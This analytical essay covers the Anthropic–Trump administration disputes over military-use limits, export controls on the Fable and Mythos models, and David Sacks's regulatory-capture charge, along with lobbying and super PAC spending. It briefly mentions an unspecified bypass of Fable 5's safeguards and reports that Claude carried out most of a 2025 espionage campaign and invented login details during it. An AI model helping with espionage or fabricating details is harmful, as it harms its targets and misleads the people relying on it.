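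Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Military officials had a reasonable case that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to use weapons within the law. Anthropic could reply that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and that no supplier has to sell a product for every legal use.

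In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised "woke AI" as he announced that the military would use Grok, and Semafor reported that he meant Anthropic. By then the phrase could mean a company's limits on military use, which are unrelated to DEI or to how a chatbot answers questions about the death penalty.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media group, he accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors too. OpenAI meanwhile accepted a contract that allowed "any lawful purpose", with an added statement that existing law and policy did not permit the uses Anthropic was worried about.

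Sacks joined in on 1 March by sharing an old interview with the investor Marc Andreessen. In it, Andreessen said Biden officials had told technology leaders they would protect two or three big AI companies from competition and control them. Sacks wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone straight from the administration to Anthropic, MRC Free Speech America reported.

Sacks's post, unusually, connected the hires to regulatory capture. If officials had planned to hand the industry to a few companies and then taken jobs at one of them, that would be a classic warning sign. But Andreessen was giving his own account of private meetings, and Sacks did not show that the people Anthropic hired had said any of what Andreessen described. The plan, if it existed, ended with Biden's term. The post also had no bearing on whether the Pentagon should be able to use Claude for surveillance.

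In a leaked message to staff that March, Amodei wrote that the administration was hostile to Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation, had told the truth about risks such as job losses, and had kept to its limits on military use. He later apologised for the tone. The message makes his warm words about shared goals in his October 2025 statement look more diplomatic than candid.

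Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked most of the government's measures. She found that the department's records listed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the label, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, partly because the country was in a military conflict. Lin ruled in August that the blacklisting was illegal, but the Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

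### The June export controls

The administration's next move against Anthropic began in June 2026, when officials asked Amodei to voluntarily withdraw Fable 5 after someone discovered a way around its safeguards. He refused, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that this was "a bad decision", Kahn writes, citing Politico. The administration then imposed export controls on Fable and the more powerful Mythos.

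More than 100 independent security experts signed a letter against the controls. They argued that other available models already had the abilities in question and that people defending computer systems needed them. The government relaxed the controls on Mythos on 26 June and lifted those on Fable four days later.

Politics clearly affected the argument. Anthropic had asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to assess the problem, and a former White House official mocked the choice because her X profile listed her pronouns and showed her in a hat supporting Democrats. Unnamed officials described Amodei as arrogant and hard to reach, though Anthropic said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the White House's call. But hostility can't be the whole explanation. On the day the government relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI, which had much better relations with Trump, announced it was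 holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### Whether the capture charge played a part

Sacks kept repeating the charge of regulatory capture during these months, and Kahn treats it as part of the background to both disputes, but it is not among the reasons on record for the government's actions. The recorded reasons for the Pentagon's label are Anthropic's contract terms and its criticism of the department in the press, while those for the export controls are the gap in Fable's safeguards and what Mythos could do. Amodei thought Anthropic's support for regulation had contributed to the hostility, which is plausible, but he was guessing at other people's motives.

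During the argument over export controls, one official cited Anthropic's warnings as a reason for the government to step in, telling Politico that a company can't say its product "might destroy the world" and then expect to be left alone.

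## The interests and money on both sides

Critics responded by accusing Sacks of regulatory capture. Gizmodo wrote that his remarks about regulatory capture should "ring entirely hollow" because he seemed to be benefiting from it himself.

This reply combines the complaint that Sacks had a conflict of interest, because he could profit personally from policies he worked on, with the complaint that technology investors as a group had captured federal AI policy through him. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because an official with a conflict of interest can still make good policy, and an industry can capture policy through an official who owns no shares.

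### What Sacks sold and kept

Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House can waive this rule, and gave Sacks waivers for both crypto and AI. In the waivers, it said that he had sold or was selling most of his assets in those fields, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in crypto, of which at least $85 million was his own, according to Weiss (2025). Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that he also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. The xAI sale is the most relevant to this dispute, because xAI competes with Anthropic and a stake in it would have given Sacks a direct reason to want Anthropic to fail.

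The investments Sacks kept became a scandal on 30 November 2025, when The New York Times published *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*. Reporters counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, held directly or through Craft, and linked 449 of them to AI. The filings listed 438 of those 449 as software or hardware companies, although 41 of the 449 had "AI" in their names. One waiver described the data company Palantir as "software as a service", while Palantir's website advertised AI-powered automation.

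The White House said Sacks had sold or started to sell over 99% of the holdings that could raise a conflict. That figure and the newspaper's count of 449 AI stakes could both be accurate, because they depend on which companies are included. The White House left out most software firms, saying AI wasn't yet a material part of their business. The newspaper included any firm that promoted AI services, and by 2025 a large share of software startups did. The filings don't include the value of what he kept or the dates of his sales, so outsiders can't tell whether the 449 stakes were worth a lot or fairly little.

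The investigation's clearest example of possible personal gain involves crypto. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins (digital currencies that hold a constant price, usually $1). Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, a company that serves stablecoin issuers and advertised that its service fit the new law. At BitGo's 2023 valuation, that stake was worth more than $130 million. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, replied that the law contained nothing specifically for BitGo.

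The AI examples are weaker. Vultron, one of Sacks's investments, makes AI software for government contractors. It named him when it announced $22 million in funding in July 2025, but its chief executive said it had secured the money before Sacks took office. Anduril, a military technology company he also invested in, won an Army contract after the administration's AI plan promoted military uses of AI, but it had worked with the Army before.

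Sacks denied having profited. "It's actually cost me a lot of money to serve," he said on *All-In*, adding that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that they were "sham ethics waivers" without any rigorous analysis. Sacks may well have lost money by selling, since AI shares rose sharply afterward, but he could still have had a conflict of interest over the investments he kept.

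### The 130-day limit

On 17 September 2025, four weeks before Sacks's post about Anthropic, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress questioned whether he was still entitled to his part-time status. In a letter, they asked him to list every day he had worked for the government (Senator Warren's office, 2025). He could keep working for Craft only if he stayed within his 130-day limit. By the letter's count, 167 business days had passed since the inauguration, so Sacks would already have exceeded the limit if he had worked on four-fifths of them.

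Craft said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. He had originally asked for an equal split, according to an earlier Warren letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. Half of the year's working days is about 125, which leaves very little room, because any day with more than trivial government work counts, including one spent answering official emails in San Francisco. Nobody has published his total. If he exceeded the limit, he broke an important ethics rule, but that would not show whether Anthropic was behind the state AI laws.

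### Whether investors captured federal policy

Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture requires both deliberate industry influence and harm to the public. Sacks's critics can show that he had more influence on policy than he could show Anthropic had. He helped write the AI Action Plan, worked to loosen controls on chip exports and helped shape the December 2025 order against state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the order for months, according to Michigan Public, and Trump had shelved the idea the first few times Sacks suggested it.

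Sacks kept some of this influence after leaving the post. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that Trump postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026 after Sacks passed on the industry's concerns about it. This looks like corrosive capture, meaning regulatory capture that weakens rules.

The industry also gained. Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, and analysts thought Nvidia, which makes most of them, could earn up to $200 billion from it. Some White House officials worried that China would get access to the chips. Jessica Hoffman said none of Sacks's holdings benefited. That is a good answer to the complaint about his conflict of interest, but it doesn't address regulatory capture.

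It's much harder to show that these policies were bad for the public. If Sacks is right that 50 sets of state rules would slow American AI and help China, then overriding them serves the public as well as his friends. A Fortune (2025) article defended him partly along these lines. It argued that an experienced investor was better placed to shape AI policy than a legislator who barely understood technology, and that someone worth an estimated $2 billion was unlikely to have gone to Washington to enrich himself. It accepted that he and his friends would gain if he did the job well.

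The charge against Sacks is therefore better supported than his charge against Anthropic, because his influence on policy is better documented, but neither can be settled without deciding what is good for the public. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wants to pause the race to superintelligence, avoided this problem by attacking Sacks's policies directly. He told NPR that he was less bothered by the conflicts of interest than by Sacks's judgment.

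### Federal lobbying

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. In the table, the 2025 figures for Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia come from Issue One, a non-profit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Most of the other figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

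| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Google | $16.6 million (all of Alphabet, its parent) | $6.5 million (Google only) |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | About $2.5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | Just over $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $2.2 million |

TheFly reported that Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $1 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, its first quarter above that amount. Anthropic also spent more than $1 million that quarter, which ended two weeks before Sacks's post.

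When Sacks accused Anthropic of using fearmongering for regulatory capture, the company had spent about $2.3 million on federal lobbying that year, while Meta had spent $19.6 million. Anthropic's quarterly spending grew from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Meta remained far ahead, spending $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

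Anthropic spent some of its increase on defending itself. In early 2026 its lobbyists reported discussing military procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use policies, which were the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. In the second quarter they worked on safety standards and on export controls, which the government imposed on Anthropic's models that June. Companies don't have to say how much they spend on each subject, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the $3.5 million went to promoting AI regulation.

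These totals also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where Sacks said the damage was happening, so even a company with a total of zero could have a lot of influence in Sacramento.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light regulation of AI, began in August 2025 and has raised more than $140 million. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates, as long as they don't give candidates money or coordinate with their campaigns. The network's main donors include Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

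The founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had each given $12.5 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). They gave another $25 million between them in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). However, Leading the Future isn't an arm of the White House, and its launch reportedly annoyed officials there.

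Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, according to Earle's *New York Post* article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026). Public First Action belongs to a network that two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, set up to counter Leading the Future. The donations came to less than a third of what Leading the Future raised, but they were more than Meta's record lobbying bill for all of 2025. That October, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability" (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Anthropic's donations show that this is true of most of the money but not all of it.

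The two sides fought most openly over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent $8.16 million against him, far more than it spent on any other candidate. Earle put spending by Anthropic-affiliated groups to help him at $10 million, including $3 million from Public First Action to a PAC that supported him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

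Anthropic's money helped Bores, whose bill Jack Clark had publicly criticised in 2025. The company may have preferred the final version, after the governor's changes, or it may have wanted to show legislators that they could regulate AI without losing their seats. Leading the Future had the opposite incentive, because an expensive defeat for Bores could discourage other legislators from regulating AI. His defeat doesn't show that Leading the Future's spending worked, because the groups supporting him seem to have spent at least as much.

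By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent about $27 million on primaries and $7 million on the general election, roughly a quarter of what it had raised. It supported candidates from both parties, including Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but AI money probably had little to do with it, because both networks spread their support widely and much else was at stake.

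Leading the Future deserves the same scrutiny over fearmongering as Anthropic. Wired reported in May 2026 that Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with the network, was funding a campaign that paid influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. A month later, a watchdog group called The Midas Project connected Build American AI to fake social media accounts. One posed as an AI critic and shared memes promoting violence to stop AI. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. China may well be a serious competitor. Faking an extremist is worse than exaggerating that threat, because it deceives people about what the other side believes.

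### The alleged safety network

Sacks and Krishnan argued that Anthropic was part of a well-funded network of AI safety groups. The groups do share some large funders, who have close ties to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

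These ties could grow stronger. Dario Amodei wrote in early 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They became much richer when the company went public that November. If much of the money goes to AI safety groups, those groups will depend more on Anthropic's success than they did when Sacks made his accusation.

Sharing funders with these groups doesn't give Anthropic control over what they say. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn. The organisers counted more than 1,000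 signatures within a week.

Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars. So a group that had received money from one early Anthropic investor, and the co-founder of another investor's institute, publicly attacked the company just as it was offering shares to the public. It would be strange for them to do that if they worked for Anthropic.

Some signatories were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the statement isn't purely the view of safety groups. But it doesn't refute all of Sacks's argument. The groups that think Anthropic is reckless generally want stricter AI laws than Anthropic does, and their campaigns could still help produce laws that suit the company. A small circle of donors does pay for much of the work on AI risk.

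The other side also has a few rich donors with overlapping investments, so if that makes a movement suspect, both movements are suspect. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group that wants tighter regulation of finance, calculated from election records that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given $74 million to the main crypto and AI PACs, and that the Brockmans had given $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz is also an investor in Brockman's company.

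### What an interest says about an argument

These financial interests don't determine who is right about AI. Sacks argued that a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would cover smaller companies as computing got cheaper. Anyone can check this with a formula and a price for renting chips, and the answer is the same whether or not he owns shares in AI startups. People who would profit from a conclusion are sometimes right and often know the subject best, so it is a mistake to dismiss their arguments because of their interests.

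Someone's interests matter more when people have to take their word for a fact. Suppose a new AI model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and its developer would announce the danger 90% of the time if it were. If the model were safe, a developer with nothing to gain might still raise a false alarm 10% of the time, while one that profits from alarm might do so 60% of the time.

| | Chance of danger before the announcement | Chance of danger after it |
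|---|---|---|
| Developer with nothing to gain | 20% | 69% |
| Developer that profits from alarm | 20% | 27% |

In this invented example, the second developer's warning is weak evidence, but it is still a reason to think danger slightly more likely. People who conclude from a self-interested warning that the danger must be fake are also mistaken. They should look for evidence from someone else.

Disclosure helps them decide where to look. Several claims in this dispute rest largely on the word of someone with a stake in it:

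| Who made the claim | Their interest | The claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It sells AI and campaigns for regulation | Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign | Technical records that outside investigators could examine |
| Sacks | He kept hundreds of technology investments | Government service cost him money | Values and sale dates for his holdings |
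| Marc Andreessen | His firm invests in AI and funds Leading the Future | Biden officials planned to protect two or three big AI companies | Notes of the meetings or accounts from others who were there |
| Reid Hoffman | His firm invested in Anthropic | Anthropic is one of "the good guys" | Evidence of how it behaves when safety costs it money |

A statement needs less supporting evidence when it goes against the speaker's own interest. Anthropic had little to gain by admitting that Claude invented login details during the espionage campaign, and Sacks had little to gain by accepting part of the company's warning about Mythos.
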